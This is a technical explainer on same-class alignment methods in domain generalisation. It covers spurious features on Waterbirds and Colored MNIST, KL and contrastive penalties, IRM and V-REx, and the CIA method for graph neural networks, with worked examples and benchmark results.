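# Aligning same-class examples across environments to suppress spurious features: KL and contrastive objectives and their cost to learned representations

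## Spurious features, environments and same-class alignment

Same-class alignment is a family of methods for training classifiers, mostly image classifiers, to work on data gathered under conditions their training set did not cover. The methods take examples that share a label but come from different sources, such as two hospitals or two cameras, and add a penalty to the training loss when the network's outputs or internal vectors for those examples differ. The penalty is meant to stop the network from relying on cues that correlate with the label in one source but not in another. The methods belong to the field of domain generalisation. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists representation alignment as one of the field's four main families of methods, beside invariant prediction, data augmentation and ensembles. "Alignment" here means bringing representations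 together, not aligning an AI system with human aims.

### A classifier that reads the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against forest, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained on this set reached 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to the same mix, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

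The cause lies in what ordinary training optimises. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the pooled training data:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The formula does not depend on why a prediction is right. A rule that uses only the background is correct on 95% of the training images, and a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only about 1.2 points of training accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that such cues also tend to be easier to detect than the object itself.

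The order in which the network learned fits this account. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%, which is far below chance and about what classifying by background alone would give. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. But it had mostly memorized those exceptions, since it still misclassified about 40% of new images of the same kind.

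Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, looked for the same dependence inside a network. They trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into five classes, assigning each class a colour and applying it to a chosen share of that class's training images. When the share was 95%, the vectors in the last hidden layer depended heavily on colour, although the network was trained only to predict the digit class. As the share rose, the estimated information in those vectors increased for colour and decreased for the digit class.

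### Environments, features and the two halves of a network

An environment, often called a "domain" in the literature, is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as a single hospital, camera, country or image style. Environment *e* supplies examples from its own distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ over inputs and labels. Arjovsky and colleagues use photographs of cows to show why it helps to keep environments separate. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The difference is evidence that grass is incidental to being a cow, and pooling and shuffling the photographs discards that evidence.

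Grass here is a spurious feature, a property of the input whose relation to the label changes between environments. The shape of the animal is a stable feature, because its relation to the label is the same everywhere. Vuong and colleagues formalize this by requiring that the probability of each label given a stable factor $z_c$ be the same in every environment. The distribution of $z_c$ itself may vary, for example because one country has more cows.

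Waterbirds has no countries or cameras to define environments, so the background label defines them instead. A gull on a lake and a gull in a forest are examples of the same class from different environments. Each combination of class and background is a group, which gives four groups.

The network is a composition of two functions, $f = h \circ g$. The encoder $g$ turns an image into a vector, called its representation or embedding, and the classifier head $h$, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into a probability for each class. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls these two parts the featurizer and the classifier. A spurious feature does harm when the encoder keeps it and the head uses it, so a penalty can discourage either step.

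### The training objective

Let $P$ be the set of pairs $(i,j)$ with the same label, $y_i=y_j$, and different environments, $e_i\neq e_j$. Same-class alignment minimises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the ERM loss. In the second, $d$ measures how differently the network handles the two examples, and the alignment weight $\lambda$ scales that difference. Prediction alignment computes $d$ from the class probabilities $f(x_i)$ and $f(x_j)$, usually as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Embedding alignment computes $d$ from the vectors $g(x_i)$ and $g(x_j)$, either as a distance or through a contrastive loss, which also pushes examples of different classes apart.

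Each training step draws a batch of images from several environments, runs them through the network, forms the same-class pairs, adds the two loss terms and updates the weights by gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues measure misalignment as the average Euclidean distance between the embeddings of all pairs from two groups of the same class. Their training loss weights the contrastive term by λ and the classification term by 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1. The idea of matching same-class inputs is older. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, credit it to Motiian and colleagues (2017).

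A network that relies on the background produces different outputs for the gull on the lake and the gull in the forest, so it incurs a penalty on that pair and every pair like it. A network that relies on the bird produces nearly the same output for both images and incurs almost no penalty. With λ = 0 the objective is plain ERM. As λ grows, the optimal network fits the training labels less closely but agrees more across environments. A network that maps every image to one point has a penalty of zero. This is the extreme case of what researchers call collapse, and only the classification loss discourages it.

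### Why the comparison stays within a class

An earlier, influential method compared whole environments without regard to class labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used labelled examples from one environment, the source, and unlabelled examples from another, the target. Two heads on a shared encoder predict an example's label and its environment. Each head is trained to reduce its own loss, while the encoder is trained to reduce the label head's loss and increase the environment head's. To do this, a layer between the encoder and the environment head passes vectors forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. If training succeeds, the embeddings satisfy marginal invariance, meaning that their distribution $P(g(X)\mid E=e)$ is the same for every environment *e*. Without target labels, Ganin and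 colleagues had no direct way to compare the environments class by class, but they reported considerable gains on sentiment and image benchmarks.

Marginal invariance penalizes a correct encoder when environments contain the classes in different proportions. Suppose 100 photographs taken at a lake show 90 waterbirds and 10 landbirds, while 100 taken in a forest show 10 waterbirds and 90 landbirds. Suppose also that the encoder maps each image to one of two points, W or L. A perfect encoder maps all waterbirds to W, which puts 90% of the lake images there but only 10% of the forest images. The environment head can use this difference to predict the environment, so the adversarial penalty pushes the encoder away from the correct mapping.

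How far it pushes is easy to work out. Let *a* be the share of waterbirds placed at W and *b* the share of landbirds placed there, and suppose the encoder handles a given kind of bird identically in both places. Equal distributions then require

$$0.9a+0.1b=0.1a+0.9b,$$

which holds only if *a* = *b*. The position of an image now carries no information about its class, and accuracy averaged over the two environments is 50%. An encoder can do somewhat better if it handles lake waterbirds and forest waterbirds differently. It might move 40 of the lake waterbirds to L and 40 of the forest landbirds to W, so that each environment has 50 images at each point, for an error rate of 40%. No arrangement beats that. If a share *q* of the images sits at W in both environments, the error is at least |0.9 − *q*| at the lake and |*q* − 0.1| in the forest, and the two always add up to 0.8 or more. Even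 the 40% is available only to an encoder that uses the surroundings, which are exactly what alignment was meant to remove. With milder proportions, 60 to 40 against 40 to 60, the same calculation gives a floor of 10%.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind on the joint error of any method that learns invariant representations when label proportions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that under these conditions, better alignment of the feature distributions means worse joint error. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) describes a counterpart to the case *a* = *b*, in which forced invariance may mix the features of all classes until the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

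The theory behind domain-adversarial training allows this failure. Ganin and colleagues' starting bound limits the target error by the sum of the source error, a measure of how distinguishable the two environments are, a term β and some terms for sample size. β is at least the lowest total error that any single classifier can reach on both environments. Adversarial training lowers the source error and the distinguishability but does not control β. In the lake and forest example, perfect alignment reduces distinguishability to zero but raises β to at least 0.8, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

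Comparing examples within a class removes the conflict. Class-conditional invariance requires $P(g(X)\mid Y=y, E=e)$ to be the same in every environment *e* for each class *y*. The perfect encoder meets this condition because it maps every waterbird to W and every landbird to L, whether a place has 90 birds of that class or 10. A penalty on same-class pairs pushes towards the condition. A plain distance penalty is stricter, since it reaches zero only when the paired embeddings coincide, whereas class-conditional invariance lets embeddings vary within a class if their distribution is the same in every environment.

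Mahajan and colleagues cite several earlier works that found the class-conditional version better when class proportions vary, but they also show that a model can satisfy it and still fail in a new environment. The theoretical advantage has been hard to see on standard benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran domain-adversarial training with and without class conditioning on seven datasets, and the average accuracies differed by half a point or less under each of three methods for choosing settings.

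Arjovsky and colleagues identify another obstacle to marginal matching besides unequal class proportions. The distribution of a stable feature may itself differ between environments, and equalising it then enforces the wrong invariance. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), instead requires the same classifier head to be optimal in every environment.

### Datasets and measures of accuracy

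Two of the usual test beds, Waterbirds and CelebA, come with labelled groups. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits, has a spurious feature of known strength, the digit's colour. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments.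 ERM's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, where guessing would give 50%.

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven object classes in four styles (art, cartoon, photograph and sketch). Each style serves as an environment, and the dataset has no deliberately added spurious cue. PACS and Colored MNIST are both part of DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and common tuning rules. They trained 45,900 networks for the first comparison.

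Papers report three measures on these datasets. Average accuracy is the share of all test examples the model classifies correctly. The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the accuracy in an environment the model never saw in training. DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, trains on the rest and averages the results. This average can hide very low accuracy in one environment. For example, ERM's 52.0% on Colored MNIST is the average of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%, the last from the environment where the colours are reversed.

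All such figures also depend on how the experimenter chose the settings, including λ. DomainBed's first selection rule uses validation data from the training environments, and its second holds out one training environment at a time. Its third uses labelled data from the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard as valid benchmarking. Switching from the first rule to the third is alone enough to raise ERM's score in the reversed-colour environment from 10.0% to 30.0%. Waterbirds has a milder form of the same issue because its validation set is balanced across backgrounds, whereas a random sample of the training data would be skewed. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with skewed validation data.

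## How alignment suppresses a spurious feature

The alignment penalty grows with every difference between same-class examples from different environments, whether it comes from the background or the bird, because the penalty has no separate term for the spurious feature. Which one it suppresses depends on how much the background and the bird each vary. A model with two numerical features is small enough to show this exactly.

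### A model with two features

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable feature is $x_c = y + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma_c^2$. The spurious feature is $x_s = a_e y + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma_s^2$, where $a_e$ sets the strength and direction of its relationship to the label in environment *e*. It is centred on the correct label when $a_e = 1$ and on the opposite label when $a_e = -1$. All noise is Gaussian and independent. The network computes $z = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts the sign of *z*. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) and *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) analyse versions of this model with many features of each kind.

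Take example *i* from environment 1 and example *j* from environment 2, both of class *y*. The label contributes the same amount to both stable features, so it cancels:

$$z_i - z_j = w_c\,(n_{c,i}-n_{c,j}) + w_s\big[(a_1-a_2)\,y + n_{s,i}-n_{s,j}\big]$$

Here *n* stands for the noise. Squaring and averaging gives the expected penalty on a pair:

$$\mathbb{E}(z_i-z_j)^2 = 2\sigma_c^2\,w_c^2 + \big(2\sigma_s^2+(a_1-a_2)^2\big)\,w_s^2$$

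Noise in either feature adds to the penalty, and a change in the strength of the cue adds to the spurious side alone.

Let the stable feature be noisy and the cue clean, with $\sigma_c^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_s^2 = 0.1$. If the cue reverses between the environments, so that $a = (1, -1)$, the coefficients are 2 on $w_c^2$ and 4.2 on $w_s^2$, so the penalty is heavier on the spurious feature, as intended. If the cue only weakens, with $a = (1, 0.6)$, the coefficients are 2 and 0.36. The penalty per unit of squared weight is then more than five times as large for the stable feature as for the cue, because the bird's shape varies a good deal from one photograph to the next while the cue looks nearly the same in all of them.

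### Comparing pairs and comparing class means

A different penalty compares only the class averages. In environment *e* the mean output for class *y* is $y(w_c + a_e w_s)$, so the squared gap between the two environments is

$$(a_1-a_2)^2\,w_s^2.$$

The noise averages out, so $w_c$ drops out of the alignment penalty. The stable feature can therefore vary by any amount within a class without increasing the penalty.

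The coefficients do not settle what a trained model will do, because the classification loss also acts on both weights. Suppose this loss is the squared error $(z-y)^2$ and environment 1 supplies 95% of the training data, roughly the proportion in Waterbirds. Write $\bar a$ and *v* for the mean and variance of the cue's strength over the training data. Minimising the loss plus λ times the pairwise penalty gives

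$$\frac{w_s}{w_c}=\frac{\bar a\,\sigma_c^2\,(1+2\lambda)}{\sigma_s^2+v+\lambda\big(2\sigma_s^2+(a_1-a_2)^2\big)}.$$

With the penalty on class means, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{w_s}{w_c}=\frac{\bar a\,\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_s^2+v+\lambda(a_1-a_2)^2}.$$

The table lists this ratio and the resulting accuracy in an environment where the cue is reversed. A classifier that used only the stable feature would score 84% there.

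| Objective | $w_s/w_c$, cue reverses in training | Accuracy under reversal | $w_s/w_c$, cue weakens in training | Accuracy under reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.10 | 7% | 9.11 | 0.4% |
| Pairs, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 65% | 6.29 | 0.9% |
| Pairs, λ → ∞ | 0.43 | 71% | 5.44 | 1.3% |
| Class means, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 78% | 3.66 | 4% |
| Class means, λ = 10 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.57 | 66% |

Pairwise alignment works well when the training data contain a reversal, even a rare one. When the cue only weakens, pairwise alignment hardly helps at any λ. The ratio falls, because squared error alone favours the clean cue even more strongly than the penalty does, but it levels off at 5.44. After that, a larger λ only shrinks both weights together towards zero. The penalty on class means keeps lowering the ratio as λ grows and leaves $w_c$ close to its value without the cue.

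In a linear model like this one, the pairwise penalty is a form of ridge regularisation, which penalises squared weights. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study such penalties on linear models that receive causal features and shortcuts mixed together. They conclude that ridge-type penalties shrink the weights on shortcuts, but also those on causal features not identified as causal in advance. Some of the penalties they analyse are set separately for each feature using an estimate of its causal effect, and a poor estimate can push the model towards the shortcut. Pairwise alignment bases its penalties on within-class variation, which in the second case above is a poor guide to what is causal.

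### What the training environments have to supply

Neither penalty specifically suppresses a spurious feature that behaves the same way in all the training environments. When $a_1 = a_2$, the penalty on class means is zero for any weights, and the pairwise coefficients become $2\sigma_c^2$ and $2\sigma_s^2$, so the pairwise penalty depends only on noise and is smaller for the less noisy feature. If two cameras both photograph most of their waterbirds over water, aligning photographs across the cameras does almost nothing to make the network ignore the water.

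A better penalty would not solve this. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a separation parameter γ that measures how much the average value of the spurious features, given the stable ones, differs between environments. The paper reports that at γ = 0 the stable features can be impossible to identify even from unlimited data. When the cue's dependence on the label shifts between environments, as it does in the two-feature model, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ² under the paper's Gaussian assumptions. Shrinking the gap in cue strength from 2 to 0.4 would therefore require 25 times as many examples. As a rough diagnostic, the paper proposes computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, taking the range across environments, and reporting the median range over features. For the cue in the two-feature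 model, the range is 1.91 when the cue reverses and 0.07 when it weakens.

Matching class means can also fail when there is more than one spurious feature. Suppose the model has two, the first with strengths 1 and 0.6 in the two environments and the second with 0.6 and 1. A penalty on class means would suppress either one alone, because each varies. But their sum has strength 1.6 in both environments, so a network that weights the two features equally incurs no penalty and can still fail badly once both reverse. Two environments rule out only one direction in the space of spurious features. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a condition that the shifts cover every spurious direction. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) uses a similar condition to prove that classifiers whose predicted probabilities are accurate in each training environment put zero weight on spurious features.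 Its condition is that the environments are sufficiently varied and about as numerous as those features.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs far fewer environments, a number that grows only as the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, $d_s$. It searches for the highest-dimensional projection of the features whose covariance, given the label, is the same across a small group of environments. It then repeats the search on the dimensions it kept, using a new group. A combination of spurious features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so successive rounds remove the spurious dimensions and keep the stable ones. The proof assumes unlimited data in each environment and spurious covariances with a random component. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues construct cases with $d_s$ or fewer environments in which ERM does no better than chance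 once the spurious means flip. Their result supports matching the statistics of a whole class but does not give the same guarantee for pulling individual pairs of examples together.

### Why equal losses are not enough

Two well-known methods constrain the loss in each environment and never compare examples of a class. One is IRM, the shared-head method of Arjovsky and colleagues. Its practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output by a dummy scale *w* = 1 and penalises the slope of the loss with respect to *w*. The other, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), penalises the variance of the loss across environments. With $L_e$ for the loss in environment *e* and β for the weight of the penalty, the two objectives are

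$$\text{IRMv1:}\quad \mathbb{E}_e\Big[L_e+\beta\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}L_e\big\|^2\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{V-REx:}\quad \mathbb{E}_e[L_e]+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e[L_e]$$

In the two-feature model with $a = (1, 0.6)$, a network can rely entirely on the cue and still have equal losses in both environments. If it ignores the stable feature and outputs $1.25\,x_s$, its average output for class +1 is 1.25 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. These averages are 0.25 above and 0.25 below the target, so the squared error is 0.22 in both environments and the V-REx penalty is zero. The best network that uses only the stable feature has an error of 0.5, so minimizing the V-REx objective favors the cue. Adding a third environment with a different cue strength would make the losses unequal. The penalty on class means detects the cue with only two environments, because the average output for the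 class differs between them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, identify a related failure in node classification. The data there form a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and the task is to label each node. A graph neural network does this by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. Their theoretical model has one stable feature $X_1$ and one spurious feature $X_2$ per node:

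$$Y^e=(\tilde A^e)^k X_1+n_1,\qquad X_2^e=(\tilde A^e)^m\,Y^e+n_2+\epsilon^e$$

The matrix $\tilde A^e$ encodes the links, and each multiplication by it mixes in neighbours one step further away. The label therefore depends on stable features up to *k* steps away. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\epsilon^e$ is a shift that differs between environments. The network has a branch for each feature, with top-level weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and lower-level weights that determine how many steps each branch reaches. In the ideal solution, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and the stable branch reaches exactly *k* steps.

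Without the graph, Wang and colleagues prove, both IRMv1 and V-REx can find the stable feature. On the graph, their Theorem 2.3 states that both objectives also have solutions with $\theta_2 \neq 0$. For IRMv1 the difficulty begins with the reach of the stable branch. Suppose it reaches *s* steps and $\theta_2$ is zero. The slope penalty then vanishes in environment *e* only if the stable branch is silent or

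$$\theta_1=\frac{\big((\tilde A^e)^kX_1\big)^{\!\top}(\tilde A^e)^sX_1}{\big\|(\tilde A^e)^sX_1\big\|^2}.$$

If *s* = *k*, this equals 1 everywhere. Otherwise it depends on the links in environment *e*, and no single $\theta_1$ satisfies every environment, so the solution without the cue is unavailable. The penalty also fails to correct *s*. For certain settings of the lower-level weights, their gradients vanish whenever those of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ do. The theorem shows that training can stall there with the wrong reach, but not how often this happens. For V-REx, the formal version also lists $\theta_2 = 0$ as a solution.

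Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of comparison between examples of the same class. *CGRL* (2026), a later paper on node classification, likewise argues that existing causal-invariance methods do not directly control how nodes of the same class are arranged in the representation.

### Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment

The remedy Wang and colleagues propose is Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA), which applies embedding alignment to nodes. Let φ(*i*) be the embedding of node *i*, and let $\Omega_c^{e,e'}$ be the set of node pairs that share class *c* and come from environments *e* and *e′*. CIA minimises the classification loss subject to the encoder also minimising

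$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}}=\mathbb{E}_{e\neq e'}\;\mathbb{E}_c\;\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\in\Omega_c^{e,e'}}\big[D(\phi(i),\phi(j))\big],$$

where *D* is the Euclidean distance, squared in the proofs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the objective resembles MatchDG, the earlier method of Mahajan and colleagues, and claim the theory for graphs as their main addition. CIA needs to know each node's environment, as IRM does. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that such labels are typically unavailable in practice, and Wang and colleagues offer a variant, CIA-LRA, that works without them.

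Theorem 3.1 states that in the graph model above, optimising the CIA objective leads to the ideal solution. For a same-class pair, let $\Delta C_1$ and $\Delta C_2$ be the differences between the signals in the stable and spurious branches, and let $\Delta Z$ be the difference in the noise and environmental shift that enter the spurious branch. The penalty is the expected value of $\|\theta_1\Delta C_1+\theta_2(\Delta C_2+\Delta Z)\|^2$. Setting its derivatives with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to zero and eliminating $\theta_1$ leaves $\theta_2 F = 0$, with

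$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta C_2\|^2-\frac{(\Delta C_1^{\top}\Delta C_2)^2}{\|\Delta C_1\|^2}+\|\Delta Z\|^2\right].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first two terms together are never negative. The third is positive whenever the spurious branch is active, so the branch must be switched off. Without the spurious cue, the prediction loss sets $\theta_1$ to 1 and the reach to *k*. This last step works only if the network can adjust its reach or has a fixed reach equal to *k*.

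### What the theorem assumes about the stable feature

At $\theta_2 = 0$ the penalty reduces to $\theta_1^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta C_1\|^2$. This is minimised only if $\theta_1 = 0$ (which also discards the stable feature) or if the two examples in every same-class pair have the same stable signal. The proof allows for $\theta_1 = 0$ and relies on the prediction loss to restore $\theta_1 = 1$. But the prediction loss is minimised only over encoders that already minimise the penalty, so $\theta_1 = 1$ is possible only if $\Delta C_1 = 0$. Wang and colleagues get this by assuming that, for every class, the pattern of stable features that determines the label is the same across environments. The proof also divides by $\|\Delta C_1\|^2$, even though this must be zero.

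The assumption is easier to accept because the theoretical model is a regression. Its label is a real number equal to the stable signal plus noise, so two nodes with equal labels have stable signals that differ only because of the label noise $n_1$. A class label gives much less information about the stable features, since a gull and a pelican are both waterbirds but their shapes differ in ways that help to recognise each.

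In the two-feature model, the assumption means $\sigma_c^2 = 0$. The stable coefficient is then zero and the spurious one is positive, so alignment removes the spurious cue without penalizing the stable feature. Alignment would remove a noisy cue even if $a_1 = a_2$. The same holds in the graph model, where $\Delta Z$ contains ordinary noise from $n_2$ and *F* stays positive without any shift between environments. The theorem is therefore as much about variation within a class as about environments, because the penalty removes features that vary within a class and leaves the others.

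A noiseless stable feature also makes the original problem easier, because with $\sigma_c^2 = 0$ the ratio $w_s/w_c$ is zero for ERM too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* for a classifier whose stable feature always equals the label. Given unlimited data and enough training time, ERM's weights on the cues fall to zero relative to the stable weight, but after a limited time on strongly biased data they are still positive. In the graph model, ERM has a more lasting reason to use the cue, because $X_2$ is computed from *Y* and so carries information about the label noise.

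### Results on graph benchmarks

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the hard constraint with a penalty and kept its weight, λ, small. They searched values between 0.0001 and 0.05 for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much each neighbour counts, and up to 0.1 for a graph convolutional network (GCN), which does not. At λ = 0.5 on synthetic data, CIA's accuracy fell to chance.

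The experiments used four datasets, two of them split in two ways, and covered two kinds of shift. Under concept shift, the relation between the cue and the label changes between environments. Under covariate shift, the cue changes between environments but is unrelated to the label, so it is not strictly a spurious feature. The table gives percentage accuracy in unseen environments, averaged over the six splits and three training runs. Deep CORAL, which matches feature statistics between environments, is included for comparison.

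| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74 | 59.57 | 57.52 | 60.75 |
| IRM | 57.59 | 59.46 | 57.12 | 60.84 |
| V-REx | 58.46 | 59.83 | 57.62 | 60.98 |
| Deep CORAL | 58.08 | 60.69 | 56.81 | 60.79 |
| CIA | 59.68 | 60.89 | 58.38 | 61.83 |

CIA beat IRM and V-REx on every split with both architectures, although it led V-REx by only 0.02 points on one split. Its largest average gain over ERM was 1.94 points, with the GAT under covariate shift. Almost three quarters of that gain came from the two datasets with the noisiest results. On one of them, WebKB, CIA scored 36.24% and ERM 31.48%, but ERM's three runs had a standard deviation of 6.12 points. On the two splits of Arxiv, the largest dataset, the gains were 0.14 and 0.12 points. Under concept shift, the case that bears directly on spurious features, CIA with the GAT beat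 ERM by an average of 1.32 points and Deep CORAL by only 0.20.

The synthetic data should suit alignment better. In the concept-shift version, the two training environments place the spurious features of each class six units apart along one axis, while the stable features have unit variance. If we ignore the mixing of neighbours, the formula for pairs gives a coefficient of 20 on each spurious feature and 2 on each stable one. Even so, CIA reached only 37.0% on the synthetic task, compared with 33.6% for ERM. The task has four classes, so chance is 25%.

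The existing method EERM generates artificial environments and applies the V-REx penalty across them. To compare the two kinds of constraint more directly, Wang and colleagues replaced that penalty with the CIA penalty and kept the rest of EERM. Accuracy rose from 47.34% to 57.27% on one split of the citation dataset Cora, from 57.80% to 62.37% on the other, and from 60.71% to 65.01% on the synthetic dataset CBAS. It barely changed on WebKB, from 29.36% to 29.50%. CIA without EERM's artificial environments scored higher than either version of EERM in all four tests.

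## Aligning predictions with the KL divergence

In the two-feature model, alignment compared a network's raw outputs. Prediction alignment compares class probabilities instead, and converting outputs to probabilities can shrink a large difference to almost nothing.

### The divergence and its two directions

Let *p* and *q* be the predicted class probabilities for two photographs of the same class from different environments. The KL divergence of *p* from *q* is

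$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the network gives the gull on the lake probabilities of 0.9 for waterbird and 0.1 for landbird, and the gull in the forest 0.6 and 0.4. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}=0.226,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1}=0.311.$$

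The results differ because the KL divergence weights each class by its probability under the distribution written first. The two predictions differ most on "landbird", by a factor of four, and that difference has a weight of 0.1 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. The symmetrised form averages the two directions, which gives 0.269 here. The related Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence averages the KL divergences of *p* and *q* from their midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), which gives 0.063. It cannot exceed ln 2, whereas the KL divergence grows without limit as *q* approaches zero for a class with nonzero probability under *p*.

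### Gradients and confident predictions

A network computes its probabilities from logits, one unbounded score per class, through the softmax function $q_k = e^{v_k}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$. If training holds *p* fixed, the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ on the logits of *q* is simply the difference between the two probability vectors:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial v_k}=q_k-p_k.$$

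Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has the same gradient with the true label in place of *p*. The prediction for the gull on the lake therefore acts as a soft label for the gull in the forest. The gradient on the forest gull's logits is (−0.3, 0.3), so a descent step raises its waterbird logit and lowers its landbird logit. If *p* is trained too, its logits receive the gradient $p_k\big[\ln(p_k/q_k)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$, which here is (0.16, −0.16). The same step then also worsens the lake gull's prediction, the better of the two, with a gradient about half as large.

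For two classes and two similar predictions, the penalty is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta z)^2,$$

where *p* now stands for the probability of one class and Δ*z* for the difference between the two examples' log-odds, the gap between the two logits. This is the pairwise squared distance from the two-feature model, multiplied by a factor that depends on confidence. It therefore has the same weakness, since noise in the stable feature still adds to the penalty. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure.

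As a result, the penalty shrinks once both predictions are confident. The divergence between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.999, 0.001) is 0.014 nats, with a gradient of 0.009 on each logit, although the log-odds differ by 2.3. The log-odds for the two gulls above differ by only 1.8, but their divergence is sixteen times as large.

On Waterbirds, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues mostly memorized its few training images of waterbirds on land. If it also classified them confidently, a KL penalty on the training pairs would be close to zero, even though the network still failed on many new images of waterbirds on land. The penalty has to act before the network memorizes these images, or something else has to keep the network from becoming too confident.

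One way to do that is to divide the logits by a temperature τ above 1 before applying the softmax. With τ = 4, the divergence for the two gulls falls from 0.226 to 0.024, and the divergence for the confident pair rises from 0.014 to 0.027. The pair with the larger logit difference now receives the larger penalty.

Another way is to penalise squared differences between logits, which do not fade, instead of comparing probabilities. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) calls this logit matching and the KL version probability matching. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) cites an earlier evaluation of such penalties in which logit matching with squared distances worked best.

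### What agreement on predictions leaves open

A model that predicts the same class probabilities for every image has a KL penalty of zero at any temperature. With two classes, predicting (0.5, 0.5) for every image gives a classification loss of 0.69 nats per image.

A KL penalty also leaves most of the embedding unconstrained. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the predictions of a linear head for *K* classes depend on at most *K* − 1 directions in the embedding. For the seven classes of PACS, that is at most six directions in AlexNet's 4,096-dimensional embedding. The other directions can still encode the background without changing this head's predictions, but a new head trained on the same embedding could use that information again.

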